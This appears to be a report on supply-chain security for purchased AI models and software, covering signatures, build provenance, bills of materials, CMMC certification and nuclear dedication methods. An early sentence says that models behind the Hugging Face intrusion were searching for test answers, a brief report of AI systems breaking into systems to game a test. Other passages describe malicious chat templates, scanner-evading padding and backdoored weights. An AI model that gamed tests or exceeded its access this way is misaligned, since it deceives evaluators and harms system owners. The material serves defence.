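An intruder broke into Hugging Face through a dataset. The site's processing system ran code from the dataset, through a loader that accepted programs and through a template in the dataset's settings. The intruder then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Model files have similar weaknesses, so a buyer should be as careful with a purchased dataset as with a purchased model.

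Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and it checked its published software and found it clean. This is plausible, since the models were searching for test answers and altering other people's work would not have helped. A human attacker with similar access might have wanted to alter that work.

### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters, and changing a single weight in a model file gives a completely different hash. To check a file, the buyer calculates its hash and compares it with a reference hash from a source it trusts. If the two match, the file is identical to the one the source had. An intruder who can replace a model on a website can usually also replace the hash printed next to it, so the reference hash should come by another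 route, such as the contract.

A buyer can also record the hash of a version it has examined and refuse any other, a practice developers call pinning. Pinning to an earlier version would have kept out the bad LiteLLM releases. It would also have blocked the rewritten Mir2k templates, because changing the template in a GGUF file changes the file's hash. The buyer would still have had a file containing a dormant malicious program, however. Pinning also delays security fixes until someone has examined them.

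A signature also identifies the signer. The seller holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches the file. The buyer must be sure that the public key is the seller's.

A model is a folder of files, so signing only the weights would let someone change the settings or templates without invalidating the signature. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a free tool for signing whole models. It hashes every file, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list, so verification fails if anyone has changed, removed or added a file. The signer can use an ordinary key or a free service called Sigstore, which ties the signature to an existing account and records it in a public log.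 A company that watches the log can notice signatures made under its name that it did not make.

If the intruders at Hugging Face had altered a model, its maker's signature would have exposed the change, as long as the maker kept its signing key somewhere else. Signatures would not have stopped the SolarWinds or XZ Utils attacks, because the signers were genuine. The Mir2k publisher could also have validly signed its own malicious models.

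### Build provenance

Provenance is the documented history of a component. The main standard for recording how software came to be is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), also from OpenSSF. Under SLSA the build system writes a record of which source code it used, what steps it ran and the hash of the file that came out. The standard has three levels for builds:

- At level 1 the record exists, but nothing prevents a developer from inventing it.
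- At level 2 a hosted build service, rather than a developer's own computer, makes the record and signs it.
- At level 3 the service also keeps builds isolated from one another and keeps its signing key out of reach of the code it is building.

The buyer checks the signature on the record, confirms that the hash in the record matches the file, and confirms that the source is the one it expected. Passing these checks shows that a particular build service made this file from this source code.

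This check fits the LiteLLM attack best. The attackers put their code in the package but not in the public source, so they could not have produced a valid record linking the two unless they also controlled the build service. The check would have partly helped against the XZ Utils attack. A package built automatically from the public source would not have contained the script that activated the hidden code, so Jia Tan would have had to put the script in the public source, where other people could read it.

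The SolarWinds attack is harder to detect from a build record because the attackers swapped files inside the build system. The record would have named the correct source even though the software was built from altered files. Level 3 makes such a break-in more difficult, but a buyer who relies on the record still relies on the build service.

The start-up could make the same sort of record when it fine-tunes the drone's model, with hashes of Google's weights, the aerial photographs and the training program. The record would tie the finished model to those inputs, but it would not show that the labellers had mistaken tractors for armoured vehicles.

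### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the libraries in a product, with each one's version, supplier and dependencies. An AI-BOM adds models and datasets. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can describe both. The drone's AI-BOM would list OWLv2, CLIP, the aerial photographs, and PyTorch and its dependencies, and it should mark CLIP's training images as undocumented.

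A bill of materials would have stopped none of these attacks. A list that named LiteLLM 1.82.8 on the morning of 24 March would have been accurate, but it would not have shown that the version was compromised. The list helps afterwards, when the army learns that a component is bad and needs to know which of its systems contain it. Without one, someone has to ask every supplier, and those suppliers have to ask their own suppliers.

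For this to work, the list has to include indirect ingredients as well as direct ones. The log-in program that the XZ attack targeted does not itself use XZ Utils, but several Linux distributors had modified it to work with another program that does. A list of only direct ingredients would have missed the connection.

The seller usually writes the software bill of materials (SBOM) or AI bill of materials (AI-BOM), so its contents are the seller's own claims and may not have been independently checked. Tools can check part of an SBOM by looking for known libraries in the finished software. Model weights contain no similar labels identifying the base model, so a start-up that used an older base model could list the newer one on its AI-BOM.

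### File scanning

A scanner reads a file without loading it and compares the contents with a list of known tricks. In a pickle file, it looks for instructions that could start programs or open network connections. In a GGUF file, Düzgün's free tool gguf-radar looks for suspicious text in the chat template and for data after the last block of weights. It can also write a copy without the extra data.

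A pass means only that the scanner found none of the tricks on its list in the places it looked. Mir2k's publisher had prepared for weaker scanners. In one file, half a megabyte of filler followed the hidden program, so a tool that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the other, compression removed the patterns that antivirus programs recognise. Düzgün's post promotes a tool, but it also includes detection rules that others can run.

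Refusing risky file formats takes less work than scanning them. A buyer who accepts only safetensors files and never runs code from a model's repository no longer has to find every malicious pickle file, but still has to read the chat template.

Neither approach checks for harmful behaviour in the weights. A model with a backdoor would pass gguf-radar's scan, and the backdoor would survive the cleaning because gguf-radar leaves every weight unchanged.

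### Rebuilding from source

Someone other than the original builder can compile the source code on separate machines and compare the result with the product. This works only if the software has a reproducible build, meaning that the same source always produces the same file. Compilers often insert dates and folder names, so developers have to remove these differences first.

Building the software again in a clean environment and comparing the two programs would have caught the SolarWinds attack, because the attackers altered files only while a build was running. SolarWinds has since moved to three isolated build environments. Commercial sellers rarely hand over their source code, so customers would have needed SolarWinds or an independent laboratory to make the comparison. Anyone could have built a clean copy of LiteLLM from its public source and compared it.

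For a model, rebuilding means training it again. Even with the same data and program, graphics chips can add up numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding errors and leads to slightly different weights. Few buyers could afford to retrain CLIP anyway. Repeating a single step that takes little computation is more realistic. The army could ask for the start-up's fine-tuned weights, compress them with the same settings, and compare the result with the file on the drone.

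No single check would have stopped all five attacks. The verdicts in this table are judgements based on the published accounts, because nobody has replayed the attacks against each check.

| Attack | Signature | Build provenance | Bill of materials | File scan | Independent rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | No | Unlikely | No | No | Yes |
| XZ Utils | No | In part | No | No | In part |
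| LiteLLM | Only if the attackers lacked the key | Probably | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| Models in the Malspark scan | No | No | No | Yes, with a scanner that reads templates | Does not apply |
| Fake models found by JFrog | No | No | No | In part | Does not apply |

### What US rules require

After the SolarWinds attack, the US government required federal agencies to obtain a signed form from the makers of certain software before using it, attesting that the maker followed secure development practices. On 23 January 2026, the White House Office of Management and Budget ended that requirement in its memo *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*.

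The memo calls the old process "unproven and burdensome" and faults the old policy for neglecting insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and set assurance rules that match their own risks. They may, but don't have to, keep using the form and write contracts that require a seller to provide an SBOM on request.

OMB's criticism of the form is reasonable, since SolarWinds could have signed one in good faith in early 2020 while attackers were inside its build system. But a single form was at least predictable. *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, predicts that the new ad hoc approach will create more uncertainty for sellers. A start-up that sells to five agencies may now get five different sets of questions.

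The Pentagon has moved towards more evidence. In May 2025 it announced a voluntary scheme that promised faster adoption to companies that brought an SBOM made by a third party and an independent assessment of their software (The Stack's *Pentagon CIO launches sprint to slash software procurement friction*). Then came a binding instruction, the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), in effect since 8 September. It covers software that the Pentagon buys as well as software it writes, and it asks for most of the checks above:

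- Every piece of covered software needs an accurate SBOM, which must include third-party components and everything they depend on in turn.
- An automated, protected build process must produce the software, along with a verifiable record of its origin.
- Officials who assess a third-party component must consider whether it has signed releases and reproducible builds, how well its developer handles security, and whether a foreign adversary could influence it.
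- For open-source software, they must also look at who controls the project, and distinguish established foundations from individuals and "small, unaudited groups".
- Sellers must report critical or actively exploited flaws within a set time.

The rule on open-source projects would have flagged XZ Utils, but also many harmless programs that have a single maintainer. The instruction exempts early research and prototypes until they enter acquisition or operational use, and Pentagon offices can apply for exceptions.

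Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the Pentagon holds developers fully accountable for code that AI helps to write. They must treat it as "unverified input" and give it the same kind of review and security testing as human-written code. A human must approve any AI-generated change to a function that matters for security or safety. For the Pentagon's proprietary software, developers may use only authorised AI tools, whose makers must guarantee by contract that they won't train outside models on government data.

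Software teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. This record resembles an AI-BOM but has a different purpose. For the drone, it would include the coding assistant that the start-up's programmers used. The requirement does not clearly cover OWLv2, the model inside the product, and the SBOM rule mentions software components but not weights or training data. A buyer who wants OWLv2, CLIP and the aerial photographs listed should write that into the contract.

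## Certifying defence suppliers

The army can set whatever terms it wants in its contract with the prime contractor, but in the drone example it has no contract with the start-up that makes the model or the company that labelled the photographs. Defence ministries have several ways to impose requirements on such firms, though most suit parts made to the government's own designs better than products already on the open market.

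### Reaching firms further down the chain

The army relies mainly on flow-down clauses to bind subcontractors it has no contract with. Suppose it lends the prime sensitive aerial photographs on condition that everyone who handles them keeps them secure. The prime has to put that condition into its contract with the start-up, and the start-up has to put it into its contract with the labelling company. If the labelling company leaks the photographs, the army has no contract to enforce against it, but can hold the prime responsible. The prime can then pursue the start-up, and the start-up can pursue the labelling company.

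The prime contractor is mainly responsible for checking that suppliers keep these promises. It chooses its suppliers, inspects what they deliver and answers to the government for defects. In the United States, inspectors from the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) may also visit a subcontractor's factory. A visit doesn't create a contract between the government and the subcontractor, and the prime remains responsible for a faulty part even if an inspector watched the subcontractor make it.

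For commercial products, American buyers normally rely on the seller's own quality system instead of inspecting before delivery. Even if the army inspected the start-up, it could learn how the company stores its photographs and who can change the model's weights, but not whether the model recognises vehicles.

In a first-article test, the government tests one of the first units off the production line before it accepts the rest. This should suit AI models, because every copy of a model is identical. But the result applies only until the model is first updated, and American government buyers don't normally require the test for products already sold commercially.

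A qualified-products list names products that have passed tests against a published specification, before any particular contract exists. A buyer can then order from the list without repeating the tests, and a manufacturer that changes its design may have to requalify the product. This works for connectors and lubricants but is hard to copy for a vision model, which has no full specification to test against and might need requalifying after every update.

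### Certifying a firm or a product

Buyers often confuse certification of a firm's practices, such as how it controls who can log in to its computers, with certification of the product it sells. A firm with excellent practices can still sell a poor model, and a "certified supplier" may have earned its certificate for the security of its office network.

The Pentagon's Blue UAS list is an example of product certification. The Defense Innovation Unit started it in 2020 to give military units a choice of commercial drones they could buy without a special exemption. American law bars the Pentagon from buying drones that come from China or contain certain Chinese parts, including flight controllers, radios and cameras. Assessors therefore trace where a drone's critical parts come from and test its cyber security. A companion list covers components, so drone makers can pick a radio or flight controller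 that has already passed. In 2025 the Pentagon decided to hand the list to the Defense Contract Management Agency.

Blue UAS goes further than a check on the firm because assessors examine the drone itself. Of the army's four questions, it helps answer whether the drone is what the seller says it is and whether it has obvious security holes. But a drone with no Chinese parts and a well-protected radio link can still mistake barns for vehicles. A listing also describes the version the assessors saw, which may have had different model weights from the one now on sale.

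### How CMMC works

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Pentagon's main programme for certifying firms. It was meant to make companies that handle sensitive unclassified information for the Pentagon prove that they protect it. The Pentagon has required this protection since 2016, before CMMC existed, but its inspector general reported in 2019 that companies did not provide it consistently, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026).

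A company's level depends on the information it handles. Federal contract information is any non-public information that the government provides, or a company produces, under a contract. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is more sensitive. A law or government policy requires its protection, although it isn't secret. The army's aerial photographs might well be CUI.

| Level | Information handled | Security requirements | Check in the original plan | Check during the 2026 pause |
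|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | Self-assessment every year | Unchanged |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | Every three years: an outside assessment if the CUI is defence-related, otherwise a self-assessment | Self-assessment every three years |
| 3 | Critical CUI | The same 110, plus 24 more | Government assessment every three years | Level not in use |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies. Subcontractors that receive the information need a level of their own, so if the photographs are CUI, both the start-up and the labelling company need Level 2.

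The 110 requirements come from NIST SP 800-171, a publication of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They include giving each employee access only to what the job needs, keeping logs of who did what, and installing security fixes. A company starts with 110 points and loses five, three or one for each requirement it fails to meet, depending on how much the requirement matters. The lowest possible score is −203. A company that met everything except multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) would score 105. Under CMMC, a company with at least 88 points can get conditional Level 2 status if its remaining gaps are mostly minor, and the Department of War gives it 180 days to close them.

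### Cost and capacity

The federal Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026) estimated that the full cost of compliance can reach $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. For the twenty-person start-up, that would be nearly $30,000 or just over $19,000 per employee. These figures are not averages. The Pentagon's estimates, which cover only the assessment, range from $4,042 to $117,768 depending on the type of assessment.

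SBA's two figures suggest that about two-thirds of the larger bill, or $388,600, goes to meeting the 110 requirements, which contractors with CUI already had to meet. By the same figures, dropping the outside assessment would save a firm about $205,000 at most.

Contractors can recover some of this money. A Pentagon official explained in Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025) that companies can build compliance costs into the rates they charge, which would make government programmes more expensive. This is less helpful to a start-up that has to spend the money before it wins its first defence contract.

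Assessment capacity is a separate problem. The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits the outside assessment companies, counted more than 110 of them in August 2026, with over 1,100 certified assessors. About 2,000 contractors had obtained Level 2 certificates through them since early 2025, but the Pentagon estimates that more than 100,000 companies need one.

Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a timeline by a company that sells compliance software, reports 1,074 certificates at the end of March 2026. By a rough calculation, assessors were therefore issuing about 200 a month by summer. Since a certificate lasts three years, keeping 100,000 companies certified would take nearly 2,800 a month. The Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028, which would have required output to rise roughly fourteenfold in a little over two years. GAO had warned in March that the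 Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors, and that frequent waivers could undermine the programme.

### What happens when firms grade themselves

MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a security score of 104 to the Pentagon in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the record until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In March 2025 the Justice Department announced that the company would pay $4.6 million to settle allegations that it had made false claims for payment while not meeting its contracts' security requirements.

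In a second case, in June 2026, the Alabama company LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144 over similar allegations about two Navy contracts, according to Secureframe. Government assessors had scored its security at −170.

These cases show that a self-assessment can be very wrong for years. We can't infer from them how often this happens, because both came to light through enforcement, which targets bad cases. Nobody has published a comparison of self-reported and independently measured scores for a random sample of contractors.

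Scores are likely to be generous even when nobody is dishonest. The Cyber AB found that its own self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment and government assessment that followed. It explained that IT staff are reluctant to report gaps that their bosses might blame on them. Outside assessors also have a conflict of interest, because the company they assess chooses and pays them. Accreditation and a code of conduct are supposed to limit the effect of this conflict.

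### The suspension of Phase 2

The Pentagon began introducing CMMC in November 2025 with self-assessments. It planned to start requiring outside Level 2 assessments in Phase 2, from 10 November 2026, but on 13 July 2026 it suspended that phase and the later ones. Contracting officers may now ask only for self-assessments. They must remove outside-assessment requirements from open solicitations immediately and from existing contracts at the next suitable modification. The Pentagon can still send its own assessors to selected companies, and the 110 requirements remain in force.

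Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave cost and a shortage of assessors as the reasons for the pause. She put the cost to small and medium-sized businesses at more than $7 billion a year, and said that over 100,000 companies needed an assessment while there were around 100 approved assessors (DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*). Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, argued that heavy rules were locking out start-ups and that the pause would keep companies in the defence market "at a time when we need them most" (Lopez 2026, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*).

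The 100 approved assessors Davies counts are companies, which together have over ten times as many individual assessors. The requirement could start to appear in new contracts from 10 November, but the 100,000 companies did not all have to hold a certificate by that date. There was still a shortage, and a company that lost a contract because it couldn't book an assessor would have lost it for a reason unrelated to its security.

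The assessors' main objection is that self-assessment has already failed. The Cyber AB argues that the Pentagon can only trust companies' own reports, inspect every company itself, or use accredited outsiders, and it considers government inspection impossible on this scale. It also points out that about 80% of the assessment companies are small businesses, which had to meet the same 110 requirements without a defence contract to help them recover the cost. The Cyber AB has an obvious interest in the programme's survival, but others with less to gain have taken a similar view. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, called independent in-person audits "a fundamental necessity". Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer who led CMMC in its early years, opposed loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (2026).

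The Cyber AB partly agrees with the critics. It says the documentation required for its own assessment was out of proportion to the security gained, and that advisers had recommended particular wording and formats to help it pass. It names multi-factor authentication as the most valuable single measure. A reform that kept outside checks on a few such measures and cut the paperwork would address much of both complaints, though it would still need assessors.

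A task force had 60 days to review the programme. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that its request for comments drew more than 1,100 responses and over 10,000 pages, and that Davies said more than half of the respondents supported the pause and some reform. That share is a poor measure of industry opinion, because companies chose whether to respond and five of the seven questions were about cost and administrative burden. Several industry groups identified a simpler problem, which is that the government marks CUI inconsistently and primes then pass CMMC requirements to suppliers that will never handle it.

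The review also asked whether self-assessments improve security in practice, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The Pentagon is relying on self-assessments in the meantime.

Davies also criticised CMMC for checking security at a single moment even though threats change constantly. This is fair of a three-year certificate, but it applies equally to a three-year self-assessment. By 27 October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The Pentagon's programme page describes CMMC as paused in Phase 1.

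Some prime contractors have kept their own demands. Before the pause, a missile unit of L3Harris had told suppliers handling CUI to send proof of certification by 30 July, and the Pentagon's decision did not require it to drop that demand. After the pause, Elbit Systems of America told suppliers to ask before cancelling an outside assessment. Lockheed Martin, by contrast, lets any supplier that reports a Level 2 status skip its risk survey and receive a "green" rating, even if the supplier assessed itself. The score of 104 that MORSECORP reported would have been high enough for a conditional Level 2 status based on self-assessment.

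### New AI security rules

While the Pentagon was still introducing CMMC, Congress told it to extend the same approach to AI. The instruction is in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The NDAA sets American defence policy each year.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) required the Pentagon itself to adopt a security policy for its AI systems within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The policy must address malicious code in model files, tampering with models, supply-chain attacks and instructions designed to make a model misbehave. It must also set standards for testing and monitoring systems for corruption and unauthorised manipulation. The department had until 31 August to report to Congress on its current practices and their gaps.

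*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, covering risks such as poisoned training data, counterfeit parts, theft and tampering. The Pentagon must then change its contract rules, or take similar action, so that contractors follow the framework. The protected items include source code, weights, training data and the software used to evaluate a model. Where feasible, the framework must build on existing programmes, including CMMC. The strictest requirements apply to the most capable AI systems, and the Pentagon must weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development.

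The framework itself has no deadline. Only a progress report to Congress was due by 16 June, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The firm also pointed out that CMMC took years to get from a similar provision in the fiscal 2020 act into contracts. It is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon met the deadlines in either section. The reports go to congressional committees, and neither section requires the department to publish them or the policy.

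After the July suspension, the Pentagon can still add AI requirements under section 1513 to the existing 110, but for now most contractors would judge their own compliance. That could be harder than it is for ordinary computer security, because a company can't check whether anyone has poisoned its training images as easily as it can check whether every employee uses multi-factor authentication.

The definitions also leave a gap. Section 1513 applies to an entity that has "a contract or other agreement" with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host AI. The drone's prime contractor has one, but the start-up that trained the model has a contract only with the prime. The new rules would apply to the start-up only if the Pentagon adds a flow-down clause, which requires the prime to pass them on to its subcontractors.

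Two neighbouring sections deal with products rather than security practices. Section 1532 bars the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek and certain other foreign sources, but allows waivers for purposes such as research. Section 1533 sets up a team to write a common framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

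The fiscal 2027 proposals on CMMC mostly aim to help small firms. The House bill, passed on 22 July 2026, would require a Pentagon briefing on how CMMC affects them. The Senate bill, then stalled, would offer small businesses and new entrants grants of up to $100,000 towards Level 2 assessments, from a total of $50 million. That total would fund 500 grants at the maximum amount, each covering about half of the extra cost that SBA attributes to outside assessment.

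### Britain's JSP 936

The British Ministry of Defence starts with the AI system rather than the supplier's computers. Its November 2024 directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, applies across the ministry and covers an AI system from planning and data collection through training and testing to use. Reliability is one of the ministry's five ethical principles for AI, alongside human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, and the mitigation of bias and harm. Senior officers are responsible for ensuring that their parts of the organisation apply these principles.

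A British project team buying the drone would therefore have to ask what the model was trained on, how well it works where soldiers will use it, and whether its operators understand its limits. A team applying CMMC would ask none of these questions. But JSP 936 is written for the ministry's own staff and has no equivalent of CMMC's levels and scores. A supplier has to provide the evidence only if its contract requires it, and a small project team may not have anyone who can judge that evidence. CMMC's questions are narrower, but two competent assessors would probably agree on most of the answers.

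### What CMMC leaves out

CMMC is meant to improve the protection of unclassified information in the Pentagon's supply chain (Federal Register, 2024), so a start-up that earns a perfect 110 from the strictest assessor can still sell a model that fails in snow. If the images it downloaded contained a backdoor, its security measures would protect those images but leave the backdoor in place.

Good security makes it harder for an intruder to change the weights, so CMMC is some help in judging whether anyone has altered the model. But the assessment centres on systems that handle protected information. The Cyber AB kept its own CUI in a separate, well-guarded part of its network, a sensible way to limit the cost. If a start-up did the same and trained its models elsewhere on public photographs, the computers that produced the weights could fall outside the assessment.

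A supplier's CMMC level also depends on the information it receives, not on how much damage its product could do. The labelling company would need Level 2 if it saw the army's photographs. A firm that never received them might need only Level 1, even if the drone used its model to identify tanks. CMMC exempts contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) has a similar limit. It covers how staff should protect models and their data throughout their working lives, but it expressly sets no expectations for how well an AI system should perform. It leaves those to a separate toolkit and to the parts of the military that will use the system.

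## How nuclear, medical and aviation buyers accept commercial products

Nuclear plants, medical device makers and aircraft manufacturers all use some products that were not made under their industry's quality rules. Their regulators allow this if the buyer can show that the product will do a particular job safely. The nuclear industry has the most detailed method for showing this.

### Commercial-grade dedication

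American nuclear plants traditionally bought safety-related parts from suppliers that ran a quality programme set out in federal rules known as Appendix B. In the 1970s some suppliers gave up these programmes, as plants stopped placing large construction orders and began buying small numbers of spares, according to *Plant Engineering* (2014), a guideline from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). To keep plants supplied, the industry developed a way to accept ordinary commercial parts, called commercial-grade dedication.

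The legal basis is in eCFR's *Definitions*, part of the online text of the federal rules. Dedication must give "reasonable assurance" that a commercial item will perform its safety function, and an item that passes counts as equivalent to one made under Appendix B. The work goes roughly as follows:

1. Engineers establish what the item must do for safety and how it could fail.
2. From this they list its critical characteristics, meaning the features of design, material and performance that, once verified, give reasonable assurance that it will do that job. A circuit breaker's opening time might be one, but its colour would not.
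3. They choose a way to verify each characteristic and decide what counts as a pass.
4. They accept the item only if every critical characteristic passes, and they keep the records.

A buyer can verify a characteristic in four ways. The buyer can test or inspect the item after delivery, survey the supplier to see whether its controls work, watch the item being made (source verification), or rely on the past performance of the item and its supplier.

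The plant, the manufacturer or a third party can carry out the dedication. Whoever does so is legally required to evaluate any departure from the specification, report defects and keep records that an auditor can check. Unlike a CMMC certificate, a dedication covers one item in one use, so a plant that wants to use the same item elsewhere has to check the new requirements.

Dedication confirms only that the delivered item has the right characteristics. Engineers must already have shown that the design suits the job. The rules also exclude any item with a critical characteristic that the buyer can't verify, for example because only inspections during manufacture would reveal a defect. This exclusion is a serious obstacle for AI.

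### Limits on paperwork and past performance

In March 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote to every American reactor operator because plants had repeatedly installed misrepresented hardware over the previous two years. The letter, NRC's *Actions to Improve the Detection of Counterfeit and Fraudulently Marketed Products* (1989), warned that checking part numbers and certificates was not enough. It endorsed the four methods, with conditions. A plant shouldn't accept an item based on a survey if the supplier's quality controls are undocumented or don't work, and a survey of a distributor must also cover the manufacturer.

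A plant may rely on a performance record alone only if it meets two conditions:

- The record uses industry-wide data that apply directly to the item's critical characteristics and its intended safety use.
- An audit has confirmed that the manufacturer properly controls changes to the design, process and materials.

Without the second condition, a plant might buy a changed product based on the old version's reputation. This would happen repeatedly with a start-up that retrains its model every month.

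NRC (1990) later listed features that make a product easy to misrepresent. For example, the product itself can't practically be marked, it shows no signs of use, or its critical characteristics are hard to verify on receipt. At least the last two apply to a purchased AI model.

### Digital equipment

Dedication began with mechanical and electrical parts. EPRI's *Guideline on Evaluation and Acceptance of Commercial Grade Digital Equipment* (1996) extended it to equipment containing software. By the time NRC's *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Items for Use in Nuclear Power Plants* (2017) appeared, the regulator had endorsed only two of six EPRI digital guides, including this one.

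The 1996 guideline sorts critical characteristics into three groups: physical, performance and dependability. Physical characteristics include size and software version. Performance characteristics include response time, things the device must not do, and what happens when power or an input signal fails. Dependability includes reliability and the quality of the development work. Software doesn't wear out, so a software failure reflects a design error or a mismatch with the job, and tests alone can't show that there are no such errors. The buyer therefore also has to examine how the supplier designed, tested and changed the software.

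No single method is enough for most digital devices, and EPRI expects many to need tests, a survey and a performance record together. Source verification can't establish the quality of existing software because its development is over, but it can cover changes the supplier makes for a particular order.

The guideline's easiest example is a digital meter that shows operators one reading. Thousands of these meters have worked for several years in other industries, and the design has barely changed over three generations. The plant buys three, tests them and reviews their operating record, without visiting the factory. This is reasonable because the meter has one function, which engineers can test thoroughly.

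More complicated devices need a survey, and suppliers may refuse one because nuclear plants are a small part of their market. EPRI suggests paying for the supplier's time and signing an agreement to protect its secrets. The surveyors may also have to go past the seller to the original developer, one or more tiers down the supply chain.

Since 2022, a nuclear plant has been able to verify a product's dependability with an outside certificate instead of its own survey. NRC's *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Digital Instrumentation and Control Items* (2022) describes the arrangement, and Federal Register (2022) announced the final guide. An accredited certifier checks the product against IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics, and studies its design, development and failures in the field. The plant must still check the certifier's work periodically. Certification could suit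 small suppliers well, because one certificate can serve many customers. But the guide relies on the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, and a certificate for well-made software would not show that a model's training images or recordings were good.

The buyer's work continues after acceptance. Under the 1996 guideline, the plant should record which software version it accepted, have the supplier report changes and defects, and evaluate each new version before installing it. Repair staff must not update the software as a matter of routine.

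It is hard to tell how well dedication works. EPRI reports that inspectors and auditors had made significantly more findings about commercial items and dedication since 2007, which could mean that practice got worse or that inspections got stricter. World Nuclear News' *US watchdog investigates counterfeit component issues* reports that the NRC's inspector general found the agency may underestimate the number of counterfeits in plants, because operators have to report them only in extraordinary circumstances.

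The Department of Energy, which runs its own nuclear sites, gives a longer series of figures in *Suspect/Counterfeit Items Reporting Data* (2025). Reports fell from 84 in fiscal 2011 to three in 2020, but a 2011 rule change had ended the duty to report fakes caught on delivery. A system that makes the buyer responsible also depends on the honesty of the buyer's staff. The department describes a supplier who bribed one of its procurement officers between 2017 and 2020. Some of the supplier's components, later identified as suspect counterfeits, ignited and caused more than $1.8 million of damage.

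### A model that monitors a pump

Suppose a nuclear plant wants to buy an AI model that detects faults in a cooling-water pump. Sensors measure the pump's vibration thousands of times a second. A damaged bearing adds vibration at particular frequencies. The model takes in the measurements and outputs either "healthy" or the name of a fault.

If the plant kept all its usual pump tests and used the model only for extra advice, it probably wouldn't have to dedicate the model. Dedication becomes relevant if the plant wants to rely on the model for a safety function, such as replacing some of those tests. Idaho National Laboratory (2025) has studied using machine learning and other advanced monitoring to meet the testing requirements for safety-related equipment.

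This table applies the nuclear method to the model. The characteristics and verdicts are illustrative and don't come from a real dedication.

| Possible critical characteristic | Methods that could verify it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The file is the agreed version | Test | The plant needs a trusted hash |
| The model reads the plant's sensors correctly | Test | Little, if the specification is complete |
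| It gives an answer fast enough on the plant's computer | Test | Little |
| It detects named faults, such as a worn bearing, at a stated severity | Test, supported by performance record | Recordings of real faults are scarce |
| It rarely gives false alarms | Test, supported by performance record | Recordings must include start-ups and changes of speed |
| It reports a loose or dead sensor instead of "healthy" | Test and survey | Testers must foresee how sensors fail |
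| Its training data covered this type of pump and had correct labels | Survey, or source verification if the supplier fine-tunes it for this order | The supplier may have no records for a base model it didn't train |
| The supplier controls changes and reports them | Survey, supported by performance record | The supplier's practices may slip later |
| It detects kinds of fault that nobody anticipated | **None** | Nobody can assemble a complete set of test cases |
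| It contains no hidden behaviour | **None** | A test can miss the trigger |
| It stays accurate as the pump ages and staff replace parts | **None before use** | The evidence comes only from later monitoring |

An NRC experiment illustrates the problem of unanticipated faults. Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring*, used a reactor simulator to build two models that monitor pumps. One learned normal operation from four hours of simulated data. The other learned to identify six malfunctions from one-minute runs, with 500 levels of severity for each. Together, the models were good at detecting when a malfunction began and identifying which one it was.

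The researchers then simulated a leak in a heat-exchanger tube, which was not one of the six, and both models did worse. Their seven measurements, of reactor power, pump flow and seal pressure, did not contain enough information about the leak. The experiment used simulated data and no vibration readings, so we can't infer from it how often a commercial vibration model would miss a fault. But no model can detect a fault that doesn't affect its measurements.

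A supplier might answer that its model has already monitored 1,000 pumps for a year. That would be useful evidence about false alarms. But if only ten of those pumps developed a serious fault, the evidence about detection would come from only ten cases, some of which may have involved an earlier version of the model. That record would be unlikely to meet the NRC's conditions for relying on a performance record alone.

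If safety depends on any of the characteristics marked "none", the model is not eligible for dedication, however well it does on the others. The plant can then change the model's job. EPRI gives the example of adding an external watchdog, a device that detects when the main one has silently failed and takes over some of its requirements. Here the plant could keep its regular tests and a conventional alarm that sounds when vibration passes a fixed limit. The alarm would miss some faults too, but engineers can verify exactly when it will sound. The model would then provide earlier warnings without being the plant's main protection. This is safer but less valuable, because the plant can't save money by dropping the tests.

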